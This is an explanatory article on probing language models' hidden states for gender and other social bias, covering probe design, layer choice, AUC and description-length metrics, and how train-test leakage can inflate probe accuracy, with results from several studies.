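# Probing Language Models for Encoded Social Bias, and How Data Leakage Distorts Probe Accuracy

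## What does it mean to probe a language model for social bias?

Probing is a way to find out what information a language model's intermediate values contain. A language model is a program that predicts words from other words, and it computes many of these values between its input and its output. A researcher runs sentences through the model, records some of the values, and trains a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a property of each sentence from them. If the probe predicts the property accurately for sentences it was not trained on, the values contain information about that property.

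Early probes mostly targeted linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense. Researchers now also use probes to look for social bias, meaning a model's tendency to link people with jobs, traits or abilities based on their gender, race, religion or age. Much of this work concerns gender and occupation.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "My friend is a nurse." has six tokens, the five words and the full stop. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the previous layer's vectors to compute a new vector for every token, mixing in information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model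 makes a prediction. A chatbot predicts the next word, while BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that many probing studies still use, predicts a blanked-out word.

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector, so the six tokens above yield 72 hidden states, or 55,296 numbers for a five-word sentence. None of these numbers is labeled with what it represents. The hidden state for "nurse" initially represents little more than the word itself, but by the middle layers it also reflects the rest of the sentence. In BERT, the hidden state for "friend" can reflect "nurse" even though "nurse" comes later, which is impossible in a model that processes text from left to right.

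### Classifiers and linear probes

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input. In machine learning, a program works out the rule from examples that already have labels. For a probe, each example, or row, is a hidden state together with its label, such as the vector for "nurse" with the label "female". A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and gives one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is not. In symbols, it gives the first label when w · h + b > 0, where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels as well as possible, while the language model stays frozen.

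A probe's good fit to its training rows proves very little. With 768 weights, a linear probe can almost always separate 300 rows perfectly, even if the labels are random. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) reports a similar case. In one of its datasets, seven in ten sentences mentioned no gender and had a random label. The paper measures probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive row above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Hai and Li calculated that no probe could exceed about 0.755 on such data without memorizing random labels. Their probes reached almost 1.0 on the training rows, but on held-out rows the AUC for gender was between 0.671 and 0.715 across six models.

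Only the probe's accuracy on data held back from training is evidence about the language model, so researchers split their data into a training set, from which the probe learns, and a test set, which they use only to score it.

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave linear probes their name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, while studying image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers that take readings throughout a network without disturbing it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a review of the method, traces the parallel work on language back to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

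What such a thermometer measures needs some care. In one network that Alain and Bengio examined, probes got 99% of images wrong when they worked from the raw input and 31% wrong when they worked from the last of the network's main blocks. Yet no layer can add information about the image that was missing from the layer before. The later layers had only rearranged it into a form that a weighted sum could pick up. A linear probe thus tests whether information is easy to read off at a given point, which is a stronger condition than its being there at all. (The word "nurse" is in the input, so anything that follows from it is in some sense there from the start.)

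A probe's score also depends on the probe and the dataset, not just the language model, and as Belinkov points out, a probe may do well because it has memorised features of the dataset. Even when the model does encode the information, it may not use it in its own predictions.

### What a "gender probe" may detect

Researchers have trained probes for gender on three quite different kinds of label, and a high score means something different for each.

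In many datasets, the label records gender that the text states. "She is a doctor" is labeled female and "He is a doctor" male. Probes can easily recover gender that is explicit in the input, and Hai and Li's probes scored an AUC of 1.000 on pairs like these in all six models. Encoding this information is not a fault, because a model needs it to keep pronouns consistent from one sentence to the next. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, call it "factual gender" and aim to preserve it while removing the stereotypes attached to words such as "nurse" and "mechanic".

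A stereotype label relies on information that isn't in the sentence. "My friend is a nurse" doesn't state a gender, but a researcher may label it female because most nurses are women. Women make up 87.3% of nurses and 4.7% of construction workers in the US labour force, according to the official figures that Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) use in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. If a probe predicts such labels for occupations absent from its training data, that is evidence that the model associates jobs with genders. A model's associations may not match the labour market. Limisiewicz and Mareček measured how far each of 104 profession names shifted three models towards "he" or "she". "Salesperson", a male occupation by the employment figures, was among the most female-leaning words in two of the three.

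The label can also be the model's own answer. Suppose a researcher gives the model a text in which a woman and a man stayed behind after an event, then asks which of them was acting irrationally. The text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "can't be determined". The researcher records whether the model chooses that answer, the stereotyped person or the other person, and trains the probe to predict the choice from the hidden states. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*.

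Only the stereotype label and the model's own answer are relevant to bias. Bias about a person means making assumptions that go beyond the information given, but a probe for stated gender only checks whether the model retains that information. An auditor who tested only "he" and "she" sentences would find gender encoded in every model but learn nothing about stereotypes.

Even the stereotype label may capture only knowledge, not bias. Most American nurses are women, and a model can encode that statistic without harming anyone. The harm comes when the association affects what the model concludes about a particular nurse. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) includes this influence in its definition of bias, calling a model biased if attributes irrelevant to competence, such as gender, enter into its internal reasoning about what a person can do. A probe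 for stereotype labels does not test for this. Hai and Li treat their own results as evidence about representations, not about downstream harm.

### Why look inside the model at all

Reading a model's answers is not enough to determine how it treats people, because the answers depend heavily on how one asks. Developers train their models to avoid stereotyped statements. According to *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), safety-trained models suppress stereotypes on tasks that look like tests of bias but still produce them on tasks whose purpose is less obvious. Grok-4.1, a model with less of this training, gave stereotyped answers on every task and seldom refused. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed models through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the models describe more people as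 women across occupations, but the original model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

A model can describe people in gender-neutral terms and still associate their occupations with a gender, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues found in models that take images as well as text. They generated more than 800 pictures of workers in 15 occupations, with faces and other signs of gender hidden, and asked four models what the person was doing. Three of the four avoided gender in almost every answer. When asked for a one-word guess, male or female, the same models mostly guessed male, even for occupations dominated by women. For hairdressers, 92% of whom are women in the United States, the four models guessed male for 88 to 97% of the pictures. For some occupations, including babysitter, the models' hidden states leaned female even though their answers were male.

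For text, the corresponding question is whether the hidden states for "My friend is a nurse" and "My friend is an electrician" differ in the same way as those for "she" and "he" sentences, although neither sentence mentions gender. Simply separating the two sentences is not enough, because their hidden states will always differ when the words do. Hai and Li trained a probe only on sentences with explicit gender markers (words such as "man" and "woman"), then applied it to 160 sentences that named 16 occupations and no gender. The probe distinguished stereotypically female occupations from stereotypically male ones with an AUC of 0.688 to 0.873, depending on the model. It could not have memorised which occupation goes with which label, because its training included no gender-free sentences. Hai and Li leave open how this signal relates to the text the models generate.

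Other studies suggest that the relation is loose. Fuentes and Mueller measured how strongly three models represented a user as an expert, and report that changing a demographic word in the prompt could shift this measure even when the reading level of the answer barely changed. Their evidence for gender is weaker than this general claim implies. They note in the caption to their main results that there were no significant differences by gender or race, and their case for a hidden gender effect rests on differences within particular occupations. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), the gender that models internally associated with a first name changed with the occupation in the sentence, but had only a limited correlation with the models' biased job predictions.

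*Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that aligned models showed almost no racial bias on explicit questions but a great deal on indirect ones, and attributes this to the models often failing to represent race internally. If a probe found no trace of race in such a model, the result would be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model was unbiased.

### Leakage

These results all depend on keeping the training and test data separate. Leakage occurs when information about the test data influences how a probe is trained or which of several probes the researcher chooses. Suppose a hospital trains a program to recognise a disease from scans, and scans of the same patient end up in both the training and the test data. The program can learn features peculiar to that patient, repeat the diagnosis it stored during training, and score well even if it is poor at recognising the disease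 in other patients. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, includes this case and recommends keeping all of a patient's samples together in either the training or the test data.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes this mistake as a long-recognised leading cause of errors in applications of machine learning. A survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, cited in *REFORMS*, found that it affected hundreds of papers across 17 fields. The same mistake can happen in probing, with sentences instead of patients. For example, "My friend is a nurse" may be in the training data and "My neighbour is a nurse" in the test data.

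Researchers who study bias also use "leakage" in two senses unrelated to data splitting. Some, including Hai and Li, use it when hidden states carry a social attribute that is not stated in the text. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) studies "semantic leakage", where an irrelevant concept in the prompt influences the answer. For example, if a prompt describes a person who likes yellow, the model may answer that the person drives a school bus.

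Leakage between training and test data is a practical concern in research on gender bias. Pearman and colleagues reported high scores for most of their probes but warned that possible leakage in their procedure could have inflated those scores.

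## How is a gender-bias probe built?

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a label, writes or collects texts to go with it, runs them through the language model, saves the hidden states and fits a classifier to them. This takes little computing. Hai and Li probed six models for four kinds of bias (gender, race, religion and age) in about ten minutes on one graphics card and several hours on ordinary processors. The hard part is making the choices, each of which can change the score even though the language model stays the same.

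### The label

The label for stated gender comes from a word in the text, but a stereotype label has to come from another source, often employment statistics. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) instead derived it from the language model's behaviour, and their design is an early example of one that separates the two kinds of label.

Their sentences had forms such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring." They blanked out the pronoun and compared the probabilities that BERT and similar models gave to "he" and "she". The rest of the sentence may favour one pronoun too ("caring" probably does). They therefore made the same comparison with "nurse" blanked out as well, and subtracted it:

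b = log[P(he) / P(she)] with the noun visible − log[P(he) / P(she)] with the noun blank

A value of zero means the noun makes no difference to the pronoun. Across three models, b averaged −1.84 for "nurse" and 0.87 for "carpenter". For stated gender, the label f was −1 for "she", 1 for "he" and 0 for "they".

To train the probe on b, Limisiewicz and Mareček left the noun visible, blanked out the pronoun and took the hidden state at the pronoun's position. For f they did the reverse, leaving the pronoun visible and taking the hidden state at the blanked-out noun. In both cases they subtracted the hidden state from a version with both words blank. This meant no training example contained both a stereotyped noun and a gendered pronoun. The probe used the same rotation of the vectors for both labels, but learned separately for each label how much each rotated coordinate mattered. Most coordinates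 did not matter. Between 18 and 80 of them encoded the stereotype, depending on the model, so the researchers could remove those and keep the ones that encoded stated gender.

The label b describes the model's choice of pronoun. The model computes that choice from the last layer's hidden state at the position the probe uses, so that state must contain some information about b. A label from employment statistics comes with no such guarantee, and a probe that predicts it shows a match between the model and the labour market.

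### The texts

Hai and Li generated their sentences from 340 contexts, each with a gap for a person. Of these, 220 combine one of 44 professions with one of five templates, such as "The ... works as a ...". The other 120 put 20 traits and 20 activities in three templates each. For gender, they filled the gap in each context with one of eight pairs of markers, such as "man" and "woman" or "father" and "mother". This produced 340 counterfactual pairs, or 680 marked sentences. They then filled the same gaps with "person" or "individual" to make 680 neutral sentences. They followed the same plan for race, religion and age, with contrasts such as "Christian" and "Muslim" or "young" and "elderly", for a total of 5,440 sentences across the four categories.

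Because every context occurs once with each member of a pair, the occupation does not predict the label. A probe that separates the marked sentences must be using the marker.

Hai and Li then assembled two main datasets for each kind of bias. The first consists of the 680 marked sentences. The second mixes 90 marked sentences with 210 neutral ones, to resemble ordinary text, and labels the neutral ones at random. No probe can exceed an AUC of about 0.755 on the second dataset, a limit that follows from the share of marked sentences by a law Hai and Li derive.

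Other researchers use real text. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of 396,347 biographies labeled with each person's gender and occupation. Biographies are far more varied than templates, but nobody has balanced them. If most nurses in the dataset are women, a probe can predict gender from the word "nurse", and its score doesn't show whether it did.

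### From a sentence to one vector

Each sentence needs to pass through the model only once. BERT and each of the four sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, processed Hai and Li's 5,440 sentences in less than a minute. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, took about three minutes. All six models are open, so anyone can download their weights and inspect their hidden states.

A sentence has a hidden state for every token, but the probe needs a single vector. Hai and Li averaged the hidden states of all the tokens. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, did the same and report that averaging worked best for the pretrained models they tested. The average includes the gender marker's vector, but only as one of many. In "The woman works as a nurse.", the marker "woman" is one of seven tokens.

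The usual alternative is the last token, which in a left-to-right model is the only one whose hidden state can depend on the whole sentence. Pearman and colleagues used it to predict whether a model's answer to a multiple-choice question was stereotyped. Before probing, they appended the answer to the question, so the last token was the number of the option the model had chosen. Because they had shuffled the options, the number alone didn't reveal the label. But a probe could still succeed if the hidden state merely linked the number to its option, so the probe's success is weaker evidence of bias than a successful prediction from a token before the answer.

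To probe a particular word, researchers take its hidden state. If the tokenizer has split the word into pieces, each piece has its own hidden state. Li and Subramani (2025) used the last piece's hidden state in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, while *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) averages the hidden states of all the pieces.

### Which layer

Hai and Li used the layer halfway through the model for most of their experiments. To check this choice, they scanned every layer of their two smallest models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, for all four kinds of bias. On the marked sentences, the layer hardly mattered, since the AUC was close to 1 everywhere. On the mixed dataset, layer 1 or 2 was the best in five of the eight combinations of model and bias, and the last layer was the best in none. The best layer beat the last by 0.009 to 0.060 AUC, with the larger gains in BERT.

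The early layers' success is stronger evidence than the last layer's failure to come first. Both models have 12 layers. If all 12 were equally good and the eight cases were independent, the last layer would come first in none of them about half the time, while two layers chosen in advance would together come first in five or more less than 1% of the time. The gains are also probably smaller than they look, because the highest of 12 noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

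When the signal is a word in the text, an early layer should show it best, because the difference between "man" and "woman" is plainest before the layers have mixed in much of the sentence. Later layers reshape the vector to help predict a missing or following word, which depends on much besides gender. Li and Subramani saw this happen to words in general when they trained linear probes on 25 models to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, while accuracy for grammatical features such as tense stayed around 0.9 or higher. They caution that identifying one word out of a large vocabulary is harder than identifying a tense, which could explain part of the contrast.

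The model has to work out other labels, such as its own choice of answer, which no single word in the question determines. Pearman and colleagues probed for that choice at four layers per model, and the few probes that did badly were all in the earliest layers.

Probing every layer takes little compute, but choosing a layer by its test score is a form of leakage, so the researcher should choose it using data outside the test set.

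### Fitting the probe

Hidden-state values can differ greatly in scale. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B stayed around 30 to 40. Researchers therefore usually standardise each coordinate first, subtracting its mean over the training rows and dividing by its standard deviation.

The most common linear probe is a logistic regression. It converts the weighted sum from the linear probe's rule into a probability:

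p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the standardised hidden state, w and b are the weights and constant of that rule, and p is the probability of one of the two labels, say "female". A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² − C Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over the training rows, and y is 1 for rows labeled female and 0 for the others. The part in square brackets punishes the probe for giving the correct label a low probability. The first term, half the sum of the squared weights, is the L2 penalty, and C sets the balance between the two. A smaller C means a stronger penalty. Hai and Li used C = 1.

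The penalty is needed because a probe can easily separate its training rows perfectly. Once it does, doubling all the weights always pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1 and improves the fit, so without a penalty the weights would keep growing. The penalty also explains why standardising matters, since a coordinate with small values would need a large weight and would be penalised more.

The penalty reduces memorising but does not prevent it. At C = 1, Hai and Li's probes still fitted the mixed training data almost perfectly. When Hai and Li made the penalty a hundred times stronger, the gap between training and held-out scores shrank noticeably faster as they added sentences.

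To get held-out scores, Hai and Li divided the rows into five parts, keeping all sentences from one context in the same part. They trained a probe on four parts, scored the fifth, and rotated until every row had a score from a probe that had not trained on it. They repeated this with five different random divisions and averaged the results. Because the five repeats reuse the same sentences, they can agree closely even if a new set of sentences would score differently. Hai and Li had to account for this when calibrating their significance test.

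### A gender direction from paired words

A researcher can also build a linear score without fitting a classifier. Take the hidden states of several word pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "she" and "he", subtract the second from the first in each pair, and average the differences:

d = (1/n) Σ [h(female word) − h(male word)],  g = d / ‖d‖

Subtracting the hidden state for "father" from the one for "mother" cancels what the words share, such as referring to a parent, and leaves mostly gender. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives the gender direction, g. The gender score of any other hidden state h is its projection g · h, where high values indicate female and low values male. Dividing the projection by the length of h gives the cosine, which doesn't become extreme merely because h is long.

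In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) used a method of this kind called the "geometry of culture". It needs no labels beyond the word pairs that define the direction, so they could score around 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models. They compared the scores with people's ratings of how concrete each term is. More abstract terms tended to score as more male in all 12 models, although the average correlation was only 0.17. All of these scores depend on which word pairs are chosen.

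*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* replaces the plain average with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The study first averaged each word's hidden states over 6,000 contexts. In four models, one direction accounted for far more of the variation within gender pairs than any other. Random word pairs did not show this pattern in the one model where they were tested. One of the four models, Mistral-7B, seemed to need two directions to capture gender, so a single projection would miss part of it.

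A fitted probe's weights also define a direction. *Is She Even Relevant?* fits a linear classifier called a support vector machine, treats its weights as the gender direction and scores words by projecting their vectors onto it. This direction generally differs from the one the mean-difference method uses, which is Δ, the difference between the two class means. Hai and Li show that if both classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the best direction is Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ describes how the vectors vary within each class.

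Suppose that women's and men's vectors differ by 2 on average on each of two coordinates. Within each gender, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the second, which mostly reflects something other than gender, has a standard deviation of 10. The mean difference weights both coordinates equally, so noise from the second obscures the gender difference and the AUC is 0.61. The best direction gives the second coordinate almost no weight and reaches an AUC of 0.92. Standardising the coordinates would fix this example, but it doesn't help when coordinates vary together. The mean difference works better when data are scarce, because averaging a few pairs overfits much less than fitting hundreds of weights.

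### Small neural networks

A linear probe computes a single weighted sum, so it can miss some information, for instance if a label depends on two coordinates having the same sign. Some researchers therefore use a small neural network, which computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and feeds the results into a final weighted sum. But with 768 inputs and 64 intermediate sums, this network has about 49,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 769 for a linear probe.

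The extra capacity has rarely helped on bias datasets. Hai and Li compared a network of this size with their linear probe in 72 settings, each with 300 sentences. The network's AUC was lower by a median of 0.015, and it was higher by more than 0.005 in only four settings. Schröder and colleagues compared the two types of probe on eight datasets covering several social groups, and the linear probe did very slightly better overall. The network did better on Jigsaw, their largest dataset, and also when they trained on Jigsaw and tested on other datasets. They recommend linear probes as the first choice because most bias benchmarks are small.

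A network's higher score may not mean that it extracts more information than a linear probe. Li and Subramani trained networks that identified words slightly more accurately than linear probes did. They also trained both kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label that a probe can only memorise. After they subtracted the accuracy on this task, the linear probes scored higher.

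Pearman and colleagues used two-layer networks as probes, on datasets of very different sizes. StereoSet supplied 255 questions, and they set aside 15% of these for testing. With only about 38 test rows, a single answer changes the score by more than two percentage points. One probe matched the model's answers perfectly on this dataset, but a perfect score is weaker evidence with so few rows.

### Accuracy, AUC and description length

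Accuracy, the share of test rows that the probe labels correctly, is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In Pearman and colleagues' tests on the BBQ benchmark, the model Qwen-32B answered "can't be determined" to 99.9% of the ambiguous questions. Most of the probes for this model matched its answers on 99.8% of the test questions, about what they would have scored by always predicting "can't be determined". Pearman and colleagues left these probes out of their analysis.

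AUC avoids the problem because it compares rows of one class with rows of the other, however many there are of each. A probe that gives every row the same score gets an AUC of 0.5. AUC also depends only on how the probe ranks the rows, so it needs no cut-off between the labels.

AUC barely changes once the two classes are well separated. Let s be the distance between the classes, measured in units of the spread within each. For bell-shaped distributions, Hai and Li give the best possible AUC as Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is already above 0.997 at s = 4. In their marked sentences, s ranged from about 8 to 40, and all 24 combinations of model and bias had an AUC of 1.000, even though some pairs of classes were about five times as far apart as others.

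The AUC also did not show that much of the measured distance, s, came from the uniformity of the templated sentences. Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentences and kept 208 pairs in which the markers survived. In the three models they tested, the AUC stayed at 0.984 or higher, but s fell by about half or more. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it dropped from 8.3 to 2.8.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that also reflects how hard the label was to learn. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. That is 1 bit if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, 0.15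 bits at 0.9, and 3.3 bits at 0.1.

At the start they have no probe, so Alice sends a first small block of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the online code length:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ₊₁)

Here t₁ is the number of rows in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The term pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ₊₁) is the probability this probe gives to all the correct labels in the next block, and the sum runs over every block after the first. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and the total amount sent then roughly doubled at each step.

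Accuracy measures only how well the probe predicts the label at the end of training. Description length also takes into account how many examples the probe needs to predict well. It is shorter when the probe needs few, as happens when the label follows a simple pattern in the hidden states. Voita and Titov demonstrated the difference by training a small neural network as a probe on ELMo, an early language model. They compared real part-of-speech tags with a control task that gave each word a random tag.

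| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (thousand bits) | Code length, random tags (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the random tags had longer codes than the real ones because the probe needed many more examples to memorise them, even though it was more accurate on them. Code length therefore suggests that the layer encodes grammar better than random tags, the opposite of what accuracy alone would suggest. However, near-copies in the data can still distort description length. If they fall into successive blocks, the later ones get shorter codes because the probe has already trained on similar rows.

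Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used description length to measure how easily gender could be extracted from each layer's representations of their biographies. In several BERT-type models, gender became harder to extract over most of the network and then easier again, and the last layer encoded it most strongly. Near the layers where gender was hardest to extract, it was easier to extract from an untrained network with random weights than from the trained model. An untrained network can still preserve differences between input words, so gendered words in a biography would affect its representations.

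BERT-base had its strongest gender signal in the last layer in this study, whereas the last layer was never the best in Hai and Li's scan. Neither study tests why, but the texts are a likely reason. Hai and Li's marked sentences contain a single marker, which is clearest in the early layers. A biography can contain many pronouns, an occupation and other hints, and the model can combine more of these by its late layers. The gender labels in Bias in Bios come from the pronouns in the biographies, as Schröder and colleagues note, so a strong signal in the last layer may reflect stated gender without involving a stereotype.

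## What have probes found about gender in language models?

Probes can read stated gender from a language model's hidden states almost without error. Probes trained on stated gender also pick up many of the stereotypes attached to names, occupations and sports. It is harder to establish whether a model uses this information when it writes or answers questions. Several experiments suggest that models use it for occupations, but in at least one case a probe found gender information that did not affect the output.

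### Stated gender

Schröder and colleagues trained linear probes on Bias in Bios, whose gender labels come from pronouns, using the last hidden states of models from eleven families. They used PR-AUC, a metric related to AUC that measures how well a probe finds the rows with a given label; 1.0 is again perfect. Under four-fold cross-validation, the average was 1.00 for ten families and 0.97 for DeBERTa. They do not mention keeping similar biographies in the same fold, but leakage could hardly matter here, because a pronoun such as "she" reveals the label whether or not similar biographies were in the training data. Scores were far lower on some datasets where annotators had labeled many social groups. On SBIC, a collection of hate speech, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, partly because PR-AUC falls when a label is rare.

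Schröder and colleagues repeat a claim from earlier research that one linear feature is enough to capture binary gender. They compared linear probes with small neural networks, which doesn't test this claim, and found no difference on the biographies in any model family. A linear probe reads a single direction for each label, so its near-perfect score shows that one direction is enough to tell women's biographies from men's. Other directions may also carry gender, and testing for them would require removing the first direction and training a new probe on what remains.

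Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used the same biographies to test whether debiasing removes gender from encoder models such as BERT. They report compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the gender labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. (The paper prints the inverse ratio, but its values only make sense this way.) In BERT-large's last layer, compression was 23.08, so sending the labels with a probe took about 4% of the bits needed without one. The most effective treatment, replacing gendered terms in the model's original training text, lowered compression to 11.98, so the labels still took only about 8% of the bits. Applying the same treatment to an already trained model lowered compression only to 20.34.

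Extra dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slightly improved BERT-base on all three bias benchmarks. But it also made gender easier to extract from the last layer, where compression rose from 23.47 to 24.63. These results are compatible because the benchmarks measure stereotypes, while the probe predicts stated gender. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a layer as biased if gender is clearly easier to extract from it than from the same layer of an untrained network, so a model that accurately encodes the gender stated by words like "she" counts as biased.

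They also fine-tuned the models to predict people's occupations from their biographies. Compression fell sharply, especially in the last layers, and was often lower than in a randomly initialized network given the same fine-tuning. Predicting an occupation requires little information about the pronoun. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the bias in such systems may come from the classification layer that developers add on top.

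### Names, occupations and sports

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied what four open models represent about the user. They wrote 2,500 short dialogues in which users stated their gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), with every combination equally common. Each dialogue also mentioned someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that the probe had to learn which attributes belonged to whom. Another 500 prompts disclosed nothing about the user. They translated a quarter of all prompts into ten other languages.

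The probe for each attribute and layer was a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, scored by five-fold stratified cross-validation, which gives every fold the same mix of labels. At the best layer, the AUC ranged from 0.921 to 0.999 across models.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't mention keeping prompts from the same template in one fold, and stratifying the folds does not ensure this, so a test prompt may have had a near-copy in the training data. They also picked the best layer by cross-validation. Both choices could inflate the AUC, though perhaps only slightly, because stated gender is so easy to read. They also tried dialogues that only implied the user's gender, for instance through the words "as a father", and report similarly high performance.

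They then applied the trained probes to users who gave only a name, a job or a hobby. For names, they took the 50 most common first names for each gender in US census records and wrote 25 prompts per name. In the model Magistral, the probe separated the men's names from the women's with an AUC of 0.989. They also wrote 25 prompts for each of 50 occupations and compared each occupation's average gender score with its share of women. For hobbies and other items, they used a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items on a scale from masculine to feminine. They measured the share of item pairs that the probe put in the same order as the respondents did, where 50% is chance.

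| Model | AUC for stated attributes | Rank correlation with share of women in occupation | Job pairs in human order | Sport pairs in human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 0.995 | 0.785 | 97.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.999 | 0.866 | 95.7% | 87.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.990 | 0.823 | 85.1% | 75.8% |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.921 | – | 68.1% | 84.8% |

These transfer results are stronger evidence of stereotypes than the near-perfect AUC values in the first column. The probes learned from explicit statements of gender, not from names or jobs labeled by gender, so near-copies in the training data can't explain why "nanny" scores as female. But the correlations measure only the order of the occupations, so a model could rank nurses as more female than plumbers without representing either as clearly female or male. The pair percentages are also rough, because the survey had only about eight items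 per category and each item appears in several pairs.

Because OLMo's training text is public, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could search it for the source of the associations. They collected about a thousand snippets for each occupation and sport and had GPT-5 record the gender of the person doing it. The share of women in the snippets correlated with the model's gender score at 0.795 for occupations and 0.776 for sports. The model probably learned these associations from its training text. But that text largely matches the labour market and popular opinion on which jobs are female, so the correlation alone can't show which sentences the model learned each association from.

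### The model's own answers

Pearman and colleagues probed five models for their own choice of answer to questions that invite a stereotype. The questions came from four bias benchmarks, and the models were Qwen2.5 in two sizes, QwQ (a version trained to reason), Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. One question offered the answers "Her mother was very masculine" (anti-stereotyped), "Her mother was very nurturing" (stereotyped) and "Cannot be determined" (unknown). The "unknown" answer is always correct.

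Pearman and colleagues measured probe fidelity, the share of test questions on which the probe's prediction matches the model's answer. If the model wrongly picks "nurturing", the probe's prediction counts as a match only if it is "stereotyped". A probe can therefore have perfect fidelity even if the model gets every question wrong.

Pearman and colleagues tested each model under two conditions. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, they added "Let's think step by step", let the model write up to 200 tokens of reasoning, and put that reasoning into the prompt before taking the answer. The table gives fidelity without and then with reasoning, averaged over the four layers they probed in each model. It omits Qwen-32B on SocioEconomicQA, a benchmark about money and gender, because they judged those probes unreliable. It also omits Llama-8B on StereoSet, where the published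 scores are identical for every layer.

| Model | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | SocioEconomicQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 94% → 79% | 84% → 82% | 93% → 92% |
| Qwen-32B | 77% → 81% | 73% → 95% | – |
| QwQ | 84% → 76% | 87% → 79% | 95% → 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% → 84% | 74% → 92% | 92% → 88% |
| Llama-8B | – | 83% → 83% | 93% → 78% |

Reasoning lowered fidelity for QwQ on all three benchmarks and raised it for Qwen-32B on both benchmarks shown. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs had only about 40 test questions each, so many of the smaller differences are probably noise. Even the larger differences are hard to interpret, because reasoning changes the model's answers and therefore the labels the probe has to predict. For example, Mistral-7B chose "unknown" for 69% of the CrowS-Pairs questions without reasoning and for 83% with it.

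Pearman and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer's attention, which carries information from one token to another, favoured the stereotyped words over the anti-stereotyped ones. Fidelity was high regardless of the size of this imbalance. They conclude that information about bias is present throughout the network and that reasoning has only a shallow effect on it.

High fidelity only weakly supports that conclusion. Suppose a model had no stereotypes and chose between "the woman" and "the man" by something irrelevant, such as which option came first. It would still have to represent its choice to produce it, and a probe could learn to read that choice, so fidelity would be high even without gender bias.

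The reasoning condition makes the problem worse because the reasoning often contains the answer. In one example from Pearman and colleagues, the model writes about homelessness and gives "0) men" as the most appropriate option. A probe on a later hidden state can succeed by detecting this sentence, much as a probe for stated gender detects "she". Its success would then show that the hidden state encodes what the model has just written, but not that a stereotype shaped the reasoning.

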